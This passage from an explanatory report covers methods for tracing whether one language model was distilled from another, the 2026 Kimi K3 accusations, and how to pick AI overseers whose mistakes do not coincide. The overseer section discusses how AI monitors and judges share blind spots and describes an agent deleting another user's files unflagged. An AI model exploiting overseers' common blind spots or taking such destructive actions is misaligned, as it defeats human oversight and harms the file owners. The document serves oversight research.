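Finding no false positives among 19 students is still compatible with an underlying rate of up to about 15%. All 19 had learned from some other model's outputs, so the experiment didn't measure how often the method flags a model that was never distilled. The method also can't show how a developer obtained the text.

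### QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues then applied the method to three cases in which the teacher, if any, is unknown. They describe the results as preliminary because these models may have had several teachers and the candidates may have learned from one another.

The clearest result concerns QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. An earlier version, QwQ-32B-Preview, released in November 2024, was a natural reference. R1, released in January 2025, ranked first on both sets of prompts by a wide margin. The dates are consistent with Alibaba having trained the final version on R1's outputs.

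The reference model for R1 was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which is much smaller and older. OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview both ranked near the top, so the results didn't clearly point to one teacher.

They looked for a further sign of o1, which uses an unusual number of characters outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 letters, digits and symbols. They saved each of o1's answers both in its original form and with every such character replaced by a code. If a student learned from o1, training should have improved its predictions of the original more than its predictions of the coded copy. The difference between the two values of f was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students they had trained on o1's answers. For nine models with no suspected link to o1, it was mostly near zero, though one Gemma model reached 0.037. For R1 it was 0.94.

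Part of R1's very high figure may come from the choice of reference model. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.83 with GPT-2 XL as the reference and 0.32 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The controls had closer references than R1 did, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The test also used only 100 prompts from one dataset, and the researchers don't treat it as sufficient evidence on its own. One of them works at OpenAI, which had already accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and gifts from OpenAI partly funded the work. The researchers have published their code, so others can repeat the analysis.

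GPT-OSS has no suitable earlier version with public weights. The researchers consider GPT-2 XL unlikely to be a reliable reference because it is so much older and so different in design, and they included the case mainly to show what happens without a good one. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS on Chinese models' outputs, but o1 may have influenced all three, so GPT-OSS could resemble R1 without having learned from it. o1 itself ranked low, possibly because OpenAI doesn't reveal its full reasoning. The researchers call any conclusion about GPT-OSS highly uncertain.

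### Tracing a teacher without a reference

Even when an earlier version of a model exists, it may be the wrong reference. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 public models that various groups had made by further training two of DeepSeek's R1 distillations. With the original Qwen models as references, Rawat's method traced all 12 back to R1 on mathematics prompts. With the two R1 distillations as references, it traced only three, because subtracting a reference that had learned from R1 also subtracted R1's influence. Even with the original Qwen models, the method traced none of the 12 on one set of conversation prompts and four on another.

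Jang and colleagues propose a method called SCOUT, which needs only text. It returns to part-of-speech patterns but adds a baseline like the one an investigator needs for value profiles. SCOUT builds a profile of each candidate's patterns, ignores the patterns that vary least between candidates, and measures how far the student's answers are from each profile. It then checks whether that distance is unusual:

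Z = (student's distance from the candidate − other candidates' average distance from it) / spread of those other distances

Suppose the student is at a distance of 0.30 from candidate A and 0.25 from candidate B. The other candidates are on average 0.45 from A and 0.27 from B, with a spread of 0.05 in both cases. Subtracting the average from the student's distance and dividing by the spread gives scores of −3.0 for A and −0.4 for B. The student is unusually close to A, while its smaller distance from B is typical of the other candidates.

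SCOUT traced all 12 models to R1 on all four sets of prompts and correctly found that the two original Qwen models hadn't come from R1. The 12 share one teacher and two immediate ancestors, so they test SCOUT less broadly than 12 unrelated models would. In a separate experiment with 19 newly distilled mathematics students, SCOUT detected 18 and produced no false positives when the researchers removed the real teacher. Rawat's method detected 11, with three false positives for new students and ten for new teachers. SCOUT also did worse with new teachers, getting 58 of 76 individual decisions right, compared with 74 when it had seen the teacher before. Adding close relatives of the teacher to the list of candidates made it much harder to identify the exact model.

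Another approach is to model how each family of assistants writes. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted one language model to predict text from GPT, Claude or Gemini, with separate settings for each. They then checked which settings best predicted the tested model's writing, relative to how well those settings predicted text from unrelated models. The method identified the right family for all six public models with known teachers, attributing 63% to 94% of each model's texts to that family. It matched two students of GPT to GPT even though they had different base models.

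The researchers also tested recent commercial models. MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo most resembled Claude in 93.8% of its texts, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 in 85.2% and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 in 84.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro most resembled GPT in 90.6% of its texts. These results fit Anthropic's accusations against the first three companies and OpenAI's against DeepSeek.

But a similarity in writing style doesn't show what caused it, and Ko and colleagues don't assume that any of these companies distilled another's model. Their method can match a model to only three families. Grok-4.7 and four other models from various developers also came out closest to GPT. Any assistant might do so if its developer had trained it on public datasets of GPT's conversations.

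Not every model fits one of the three families. Falcon3-7B and Granite-3.0-8B have no reported distillation from any of them, and about 70% of their texts were no easier to predict with any of the three settings than with the unadapted model. For the recent commercial models, the figure was at most 0.4%. A better comparison would use recent models of similar capability that are known not to have learned from GPT, Claude or Gemini.

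### Expert-routing signatures

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, look for inherited habits inside the model. Their method concerns mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few for each token. In R1, a router chooses eight of the 256 experts in a layer, and one more expert is always active.

Li and colleagues record how often each expert handles a given type of task, such as mathematics or programming, which they call specialisation, and how often two experts work on the same token, which they call collaboration. Experts are numbered arbitrarily, so the researchers compare two models using the renumbering that makes their patterns most alike.

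An outsider can't see the router of a closed model, and many models don't have one. In these cases, the test uses the router of a mixture-of-experts model trained to imitate the suspect model's answers to 280 prompts. It uses the same kind of imitation for the teacher.

Researchers trained nine pairs of student models on different datasets. One student in each pair learned from R1, and the method had to identify which one. When the researchers could see the students' routers, the method was right for eight of the nine pairs, with a reported accuracy of 94% averaged over four subject areas of unequal size. When they used imitations of both models instead, it was right for all nine. Asking the models about their identity never revealed which student had learned from R1.

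The results are better than guessing, but the test was much easier than a real investigation. The researchers knew that exactly one model in each pair was distilled, and R1 was the only teacher, so the method might be detecting something common to many reasoning models. An existing method based on writing style got seven of the nine pairs right, so routing's advantage comes from only one or two pairs. The version for closed models uses an imitation of the suspect model, which can reveal only what was present in the suspect's text, so it is an indirect way of comparing writing.

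### Marks that the teacher's owner plants

All these methods rely on traces that a teacher model leaves by accident. A company can instead watermark its model's answers with a secret statistical pattern. If that pattern later turns up in another model, coincidence or similar aims are unlikely to explain it.

One common watermarking method divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. A secret key and the two preceding tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is green, so the division changes at each position. The teacher model samples green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A reader shouldn't notice, but a student model trained on enough of this text may also produce green tokens slightly more often.

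To test a suspect, the owner gives it many different contexts and uses the key to check what share of its next tokens are green. A model that has never seen marked text should choose green about half the time. If the share is g over n contexts, the probability of a result at least this high by chance is no more than

p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

With 10,000 contexts, a green share of 51% gives p = 0.14, which is weak evidence, while a share of 52% gives p of about 0.0003. Like the shuffling test for weights, the calculation needs no baseline from unrelated models. It only requires that a model counted as innocent was not exposed to text marked with that key.

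The drawback is that favouring green tokens makes the teacher's answers worse. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, try to get a stronger mark for the same loss of quality. The owner doesn't know what the eventual student will look like, so they use a small stand-in model called a proxy. If the proxy gives token t the probability q_t, and L is the total probability it gives to green tokens, they adjust the teacher's preference for t in proportion to

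q_t(1 − L) if t is green, and −q_t L if t is red.

Suppose the proxy gives the next word a 60% chance of being "so", 30% "then" and 10% "hence", and that "so" and "hence" are green. L is 0.7, so the adjustments are +0.18 for "so", −0.21 for "then" and +0.03 for "hence". The older method would raise "so" and "hence" by the same amount. The new one mostly raises "so", which a student is more likely to adopt and which is less likely to look odd.

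The researchers trained 100 students on marked answers to school mathematics problems and 100 on unmarked answers. In the hardest version of the test, the student had a different base model from the proxy, and the owner could see only the student's answers and didn't have its training data. With no false positives, the new method detected 55% of the students trained on marked answers, and the older method detected 24%. The teacher's accuracy was 67% with the new method and 66% with the older one.

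Strengthening the new mark makes the teacher less accurate. A weaker version left about 80% of the teacher's answers correct, while the strongest example reduced this to about 40% and produced more mistakes and repetition. Paying customers are unlikely to accept such losses. A company could mark only the answers it sends to suspicious accounts, but a student that also trained on unmarked answers would carry a fainter mark. Later training or rewriting can also weaken such signals. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that look effective right after distillation later fail.

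When all of a student's new training text carries a mark, the mark can often be detected in the student's own text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a mark for mixture-of-experts models that favours green tokens when certain experts are active. The researchers trained an ordinary Llama model, which has no experts, on 40,000 marked passages. They detected the mark in about 80% of that student's texts, compared with just over 1% of texts from students trained on unmarked passages.

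Like the accidental traces, a planted mark can't show how the student's developer obtained the teacher's text. It also can't reveal training on answers a company gave out before it started marking them. For the campaigns alleged in 2026, investigators will mostly have to rely on account logs and accidental traces, unless the companies were already secretly marking their models' answers.

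## Weighing the evidence in a disputed case

Without a watermark, an investigator will usually have several weak clues rather than one decisive result. Two models may rank moral questions alike, an output test may pick out the suspected teacher, and the student may sometimes call itself by the teacher's name. She can combine these clues using Bayes' rule, which requires her to state her assumptions.

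### Updating the odds

In its odds form, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before it × P(evidence if distilled) / P(evidence if not distilled)

Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were.

In an invented case, an investigator suspects that a company trained its model on a rival's outputs. Before running any test, she puts the probability at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. She then finds that the two models' value profiles are very similar. If 90% of pairs in which one model was trained on the other's outputs are that similar, but so are 70% of other pairs, her new odds are 0.25 × 0.9/0.7, or 0.32. The similarity therefore raises the probability by only four percentage points, to 0.32/1.32, or 24%.

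Next she runs the output test from Rawat and colleagues, and it identifies the rival's model as the teacher. She has no other known students of that teacher to set the threshold with, so she uses the rates for unseen teachers, which were 13 of 19 students detected and 5 of 19 false positives. The ratio of 13/5, or 2.6, raises her odds to 0.84 and the probability to about 46%. If the test had identified no teacher, the ratio would have been 6/14 and the probability would have fallen to about 12%.

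The 46% is imprecise because the counts are so small. A rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.2 to 5.9, which puts the probability between 27% and 65%. The false-positive rate also comes only from distilled models, and neither rate reliably holds outside the laboratory. A single threshold that Rawat and colleagues tuned on their own student models was right in 65 of 76 controlled cases but only 15 of 28 cases involving public models.

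The starting estimate matters at least as much. The same two results would raise a starting estimate of 5% to about 15%, and one of 50% to about 77%. An investigator should therefore publish her likelihood ratios separately, so readers can apply them to their own starting estimates.

### Counting the same clue twice

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the findings are independent once we know whether the pair is distilled. Among distilled pairs, a value match can't make a positive output test more likely, and the same must hold among pairs that aren't distilled.

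Writing style can make this assumption false. Suppose a student learned a cautious, even-handed style from a public dataset that resembles the suspected teacher's writing. A program that scores the student's written answers may misclassify this style as evidence of the teacher's values, and the output test may respond to the same style, so the two positive results would have a single cause.

In the extreme case, every pair that passes the output test also shows the value similarity. The similarity then adds nothing to a positive output test, and the correct probability in the invented case is 39%, not 46%. The error is small because the similarity was weak evidence. If two tests each had a ratio of 5 and both responded only to style, multiplying the ratios would raise a 20% estimate to 86% instead of the correct 56%.

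The investigator can check for overlap by running both tests on control pairs and measuring the share that come out positive on both. If the tests are independent, that share should be close to the product of their individual positive rates. She can also measure values through forced choices, since a reply of "A" or "B" leaves almost no room for style.

### The accusations against Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and described it as equal to leading Western models such as Claude Fable 5, according to Cheung (2026, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*). Fortune (2026) called it a "Mythos-level" model, after another Anthropic model, and said it arrived months ahead of schedule. The speed made people suspicious, but good engineering could also explain it.

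Within days, Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The NSA, CISA and FBI made a similar claim in September. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot in February, before K3 existed.

Anthropic's September report supports a somewhat different charge. It alleges that Moonshot saved some of its exchanges with Claude to train "its models", but it doesn't name K3. It describes the campaigns as attacks on Claude's Opus models, and Zhipu is the only laboratory it links to an attempt on Fable. Some of the exchanges may also have come too late to train K3, since Anthropic examined the period from May to July, which extends past K3's release.

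If Anthropic's logs are accurate, they are strong evidence that Moonshot had a lot of Claude's text, and weaker evidence that the text was used to train K3. The officials may have relied on the same logs. Unless they present their own evidence, an investigator should count the three accusations as one piece of evidence.

OpenAI's accusation involves a different teacher, its own GPT models. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation to improve Moonshot's models. If true, this makes it more plausible that Moonshot distils its rivals' models in general, and it means that a test of K3 should include GPT models among the candidates.

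Cheung also cites a claim by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese models. A watermark with a published error rate would be better evidence than anything else in this dispute. But in Cheung's account, Bessent did not mention K3 or Claude or provide a test result.

### The replies

A Moonshot employee pointed out that K3 was released only 15 days after Fable. This is a good objection to the claim that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable. It is a weaker objection to the claim that Fable made a smaller contribution, because a developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model quickly, and it doesn't apply to Opus.

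Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation and that some emphasised K3's technical innovations. The complaint about evidence was reasonable, since officials had published little. The innovations matter less, because a company can invent a better model design and still train the model on a rival's outputs.

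### K3's name, writing and values

In one informal count posted online, K3 called itself Claude in 7 of 48 replies, compared with none of 48 for a Qwen model. Fine-tuning on Claude's answers can produce this effect, so the replies raise the probability that K3 learned from Claude's text. They don't show who collected the text or when. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* notes that in January an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, also sometimes called itself Claude. K3 could have learned to do this from older training data that Moonshot reused. Some replies may also have come from Claude, since Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period.

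Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) compared models' outputs in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. They found that K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were unusually likely to follow the answer patterns of Claude Opus 4.8, but found no verbatim memorisation. One of the researchers, Joachim Schaeffer, told the technology site The Stack that "there's no proof" but that the behaviour was consistent with distillation. The comparison is probably the most specific public evidence from K3 itself, but it overlaps with the evidence from K3's name. Training on Claude-like text from any source could produce both, so an investigator shouldn't multiply their likelihood ratios as if they were independent.

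The evidence on K3's values is much thinner. In *The Missing Sentence*, Pakes asked models in Chinese for advice on behalf of a 28-year-old in Shenzhen whose parents wanted her to move home. Pakes fixed the wording and scoring rules before collecting most of the answers, and ran the prompt five times each on K3, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and two settings of Gemini. In 18 of the 20 answers from the other models, at least one sentence made the woman's own wishes the deciding standard. None of K3's five answers had such a sentence, although all 25 answers gave much the same practical advice.

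K3 seems to differ from the other models on this question. But Pakes left Claude out of the test because it had helped design the experiment and score the answers, so the result can't show whether K3 is closer to Claude than other models are. The test also covers only one dilemma. Even if Claude included the sentence every time, K3's omission would mainly suggest that this particular attitude hadn't passed from Claude to K3, and Moonshot could still have trained K3 on Claude's code.

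### The test that would help most

The output test from Rawat and colleagues would be the most informative of the tests outsiders can run. It would use an earlier Kimi model as the reference and Claude, GPT and other possible teachers as candidates. Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights, which would make this possible. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published such a test of K3.

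The test may be weaker here because Anthropic's customers don't see Claude's full reasoning, and the method failed to identify R1 from its final answers alone. If Moonshot trained K3 on reasoning it had extracted from Claude, an outsider would be testing K3 with the wrong kind of text. Anthropic has the full reasoning and could run the test itself or give the text to an independent evaluator.

Choosing an earlier Kimi model as the reference is also difficult. K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, and Panfilov and colleagues found that K2.6 tended to continue Claude's style of reasoning. If the reference had already learned from Claude, a positive result would show that K3 had moved further towards Claude since that version, but a negative result would mean little. An older Kimi might have learned less from Claude, but it would differ from K3 in many other ways. The investigator should report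 results for several references, including K3's own base model if Moonshot releases it.

K3 may also have had more than one teacher, but Rawat and colleagues assume that at most one of the candidates was its teacher. If K3 learned from both Claude and GPT, the two models' scores could be so close that the test would report neither. Including several versions of Claude among the candidates could cause the same problem. Rawat and colleagues also don't know whether their test would identify the original author or the rewriter if Moonshot had a second model rewrite the answers before training.

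Anthropic could use its logs for a more direct test. It would measure how well K3 predicts the answers Claude sent to the suspected accounts, and how well it predicts new answers from the same version of Claude to similar prompts. Both sets would have the same style and values, so if K3 predicted the logged answers consistently better, that would be hard to explain unless K3 had trained on them. The difference might be small if K3 saw each answer only once among trillions of other tokens, so a negative result wouldn't clear Moonshot. A trusted third party would have to handle the data because some exchanges contain customers' private information.

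### What an investigator may report

An investigator doesn't have to choose between "copied" and "not copied". She can report the strongest of these conclusions that her evidence supports.

| Conclusion | Minimum evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The models express similar values | A plan fixed in advance, reliable profiles of both models, and more similarity than in comparable control pairs | Why the values are similar |
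| They share ancestry of an unknown kind | Several unusual traits in common that are rare among models of similar age, capability and purpose, or records of a common source | Whether one learned from the other or both drew on a third source |
| One is a likely teacher of the other | A clear lead over other plausible teachers on at least two sets of prompts, a suitable reference, a measured false-positive rate, compatible dates, and separate support from logs or training records | How the developer obtained the text, and whether any values passed with it |
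| One descends directly from the other | A comparison of weights that rules out separate random starts, and dates or training records that show which model came first and exclude a common parent | Whether the developer had permission, and how much later training changed the values |

A stronger conclusion about ancestry doesn't require similar values. The public evidence tentatively supports shared ancestry of an unknown kind between K3 and Claude. This evidence comes from K3's outputs and the name it sometimes gives itself. Values aren't part of it because nobody appears to have published matching value profiles of the two models. Anthropic's logs make Claude a plausible teacher, but showing that it is a likely one would require testing it against other candidates. The published accusations concern Claude's outputs, and nothing in them suggests Moonshot had Claude's weights.

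## Choosing AI overseers that do not fail together

A developer who wants Kimi K3 to review Claude's work needs to know whether K3 would overlook Claude's mistakes. Shared training history is only one reason it might, and she doesn't have to determine how Moonshot trained K3.

AI oversight means using AI models to check other models. Developers rely on these overseers because models produce far more text than people can read. A judge grades answers, often to rank models or to reward good answers during training. A reviewer reads work such as code before anyone uses it. A monitor follows what an AI agent does and alerts a person if something looks wrong.

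### Shared values and correlated errors

Suppose an AI agent deletes a colleague's files to make room for its own, and the overseer does not flag the deletion. This could be a case of shared values, where both models knew whose files they were and found the deletion acceptable, or a correlated error, where both mistook the files for temporary ones.

When an overseer wrongly approves deleting other people's files, the developer can often find out whether the cause was its values or a lack of information by describing the act plainly and asking the overseer whether it is acceptable. If the overseer still approves, a written rule against such deletions may help. If it objects, it already has the right values and needs better information, such as a list of who owns each file.

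Either problem can occur without the other. Two models may hold the same view on deleting files while one reads logs much more carefully than the other. Two models that disagree on most moral questions may still overlook the same bug because neither learned how a rarely used programming library works. Models with different value profiles may therefore still make the same mistakes.

Shared ancestry can cause both problems. An overseer built from the same weights as the model it checks starts with the same views and gaps in knowledge. Distillation can also pass on values, even through text that never mentions them, an effect called subliminal learning.

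### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA, which applies to multiple-choice questions. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs. The agreement expected by chance is

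c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × m

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). Then

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A CAPA score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. If every question has four options and each model gives the correct one a probability of 0.8 on average, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. An observed agreement of 0.75 would then give a CAPA score of about 0.28.

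CAPA treats two different wrong answers as disagreement. This suits oversight, because a judge that would have made a different mistake can still reject the wrong answer it is judging. But the formula assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over the options, so a question with one tempting wrong answer will raise the similarity score of almost any two models.

### Whether judges favour similar models

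Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions in their own words. Nine judge models marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. The researchers also asked the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure each model's true accuracy and its CAPA score with each judge.

Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because more accurate models also resembled the judges more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

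This favouritism can arise without any preference for related models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, point out that a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. When they used one model's answers to grade others, the judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

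A judge may also favour models trained on data from its relatives. In one experiment in *Preference Leakage* (2025), a model derived from the judge wrote the training data for a new student model. The judge's bias towards that student averaged 19.3% on the paper's scale. The bias averaged 8.9% when the judge and the model that wrote the data were instead different models from the same series.

Other researchers doubt that judges prefer an answer because it is their own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is hard, so self-preference should be measured against how often the judge chooses an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges and found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality. There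 is stronger evidence that judges accept mistakes they would make themselves than that they recognise and reward their own work.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy, so more capable models made more similar mistakes, much as their utilities converge. Kim and colleagues found the same trend after controlling for company and design. Across 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published connection between these two models, but someone investigating their ancestry would want to look for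 one.

Tests on newer models mostly support the trend. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation was 0.20 for five small open-weight models, which were much less accurate.

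The pattern was less clear on Hossain and colleagues' second dataset, which was about safety. The errors of three Gemini models were hardly more correlated than those of the small models (0.32 against 0.29), so leading models don't always share more mistakes than weaker ones do. But the Gemini models were no more accurate than the small ones on this dataset. The errors of GPT, Claude and Grok still correlated at 0.60.

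People's mistakes seem to overlap less than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Choosing overseers from different companies doesn't keep them from making the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of numerical estimates, couldn't distinguish same-family pairs from others. Ancestry could still matter, since models from different families may share undocumented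 training data, but a company's name is a poor guide to which mistakes its model will share.

Nearly all of these tests concern facts, reasoning or the quality of an answer. They don't measure whether overseers with similar values approve the same misconduct.

### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Models can also give similar answers to questions that have no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar their answers were in meaning. Average similarity ranged from 71% to 82%, depending on the pair of models. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o even used some of the same phrases. Shared data or synthetic text could explain this, but the researchers didn't test either.

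Those percentages need a baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8, which the original paper treated as a sign of convergence. The original paper's pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so the baseline explains only part of the similarity. Without human answers to the same requests, nobody can say whether the models are unusually alike.

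Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' open-ended answers with their errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. After adjusting for capability, they found almost no relation between how similar two models' answers were in meaning and how many errors the models shared. A better predictor used a file-compression program to detect patterns that two models' texts had in common, beyond how often they used each character. The overlap in errors, corrected for chance, was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among those with the least similar. The relationship is modest, so this measure could help a developer shortlist overseers but couldn't replace testing them on real faults.

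### What correlation does to a panel

Suppose three overseers each miss 10% of faults, and any one of them can flag a fault. A fault then gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%.

In practice, some faults are harder to see than others. The beta-binomial model represents this by giving each fault its own probability θ of slipping past an overseer. These probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, whose mean is a/(a + b). The correlation between two overseers' misses is 1/(a + b + 1). A mean of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, close to the figure for GPT, Claude and Grok, require a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. The probability that all three miss a fault is the average of θ³:

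a(a + 1)(a + 2) / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)(a + b + 2)] = (0.1 × 1.1 × 2.1) / (1 × 2 × 3) = 0.0385

About 3.9% of faults get through, nearly 39 times as many as if the overseers failed independently. If two of the three overseers have to object before anyone acts, 8.8% get through, which is hardly better than with one overseer.

Even this calculation may be too optimistic. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs can't determine how often a whole panel fails. With the figures above, three overseers could all miss anywhere from 1% to 5.5% of faults. Chen describes one alternative in which some faults are invisible to every overseer and the overseers miss the rest independently. If 5.3% of faults are invisible and each overseer misses 5% of the rest, the miss rate is still 10% and the correlation is still 0.5, but adding overseers soon stops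 helping.

| Number of overseers | All miss, if independent | All miss, beta-binomial | All miss, some faults invisible to every overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 1.3% | 5.3% |

Real models show signs of such common blind spots. Chen found that all 67 models in one test failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. Shared failures also depended on question format. At least one model answered each of 79 science questions correctly when they were multiple-choice, but all the models failed the same ten when they had to write their own answers.

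A unanimous panel can therefore be wrong much more often than its size suggests. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. "Wrong" here means that the verdict differed from the majority view of 100 people, so some of these cases may be matters of interpretation. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between models was often a good sign that an answer was correct, but its panel was unanimously wrong on 4 of 198 science problems, and each time the models had relied on the same convention or rule of thumb.

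### The case for similar overseers

Agreement between overseers isn't always a defect. Developers try to give models sound values, and if they succeed, their models will agree that an agent shouldn't lie to its user. Adding an overseer that tolerates lying would make a panel more varied but worse. Shared values are dangerous where they are mistaken, and comparing models with one another can't reveal which values are mistaken, so people have to decide which acts they want an overseer to report. This is hardest on contested subjects, and Jiang and colleagues found that AI judges' ratings matched average human ratings less well where people disagreed.

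Variety can also reduce accuracy. Suppose one overseer misses 10% of faults and a developer adds two weaker ones that each miss 30%, all independently. If flagging work takes two objections, the panel misses 13.2% of faults, more than the best overseer alone. If one objection is enough, the panel misses only 0.9%, but it also passes on every overseer's false alarms. If each overseer wrongly objects to 5% of sound work, a person must review about 14% of it.

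Experiments with majority voting show the same problem. Chen tested every trio from 15 models and found that, on hard questions, the trio's vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly.

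Among models of similar accuracy, variety seems to help. Chen compared votes by different models with repeated votes by the single best one, and the mixed group did about 2.7 points better on one benchmark. Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to six leading ones. By a standard formula, the enlarged panel held about as much information as 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. It was less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok alone on general questions (91.5% against 93.3%) but more accurate on safety questions (71.3% against 68.0%). A developer choosing between variety and accuracy therefore has to test both on her own task.

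### A procedure for choosing overseers

1. Check lineage. The developer looks up each candidate's documented ancestors and, where possible, runs the tests for copied weights and distillation. She should be wary of any candidate that shares a base with the model it will oversee, or that wrote or graded that model's training data. This step can rule out obvious duplicates, but passing it doesn't prove independence.

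2. Collect labelled faults from the actual task. To choose a reviewer for medical software, she needs real or deliberately planted bugs in medical software, and sound code to measure false alarms. People or reliable tests should supply the labels, since labels from a model could contain the same blind spots. The candidates should see the material in the form they will meet at work, because a multiple-choice version may hide shared failures.

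3. Measure the overlap of misses. Every candidate reviews every fault separately, and the developer counts how many faults each pair misses and how many the whole panel misses. She should also check whether the overseen model recognises the faults when she shows them to it, because an overseer that misses the same ones adds little protection.

4. Weigh overlap against accuracy. She compares whole panels, including a panel of one, on faults that she didn't use to choose them. For each, she records the share of faults missed and the share of sound work wrongly flagged, under the voting rule she intends to use.

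5. Keep other checks for the faults that every candidate misses. Adding another similar model won't catch these. Some need ordinary software, such as automated tests or a permission system that stops an agent from deleting files it doesn't own. Others need a person. People should also inspect a random sample of the work that the panel approves unanimously, since they would otherwise never see the failures that all the overseers share.

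The number of labelled faults limits what the third step can reveal. Kohli's estimate of a panel's independence settled after about 200 items, but an overseer that misses 10% of 200 faults leaves only 20 misses to compare. Even if a panel catches all 200, the true share of faults it misses could be as high as about 1.5%, which may be far too high for a monitor guarding against a rare catastrophe.

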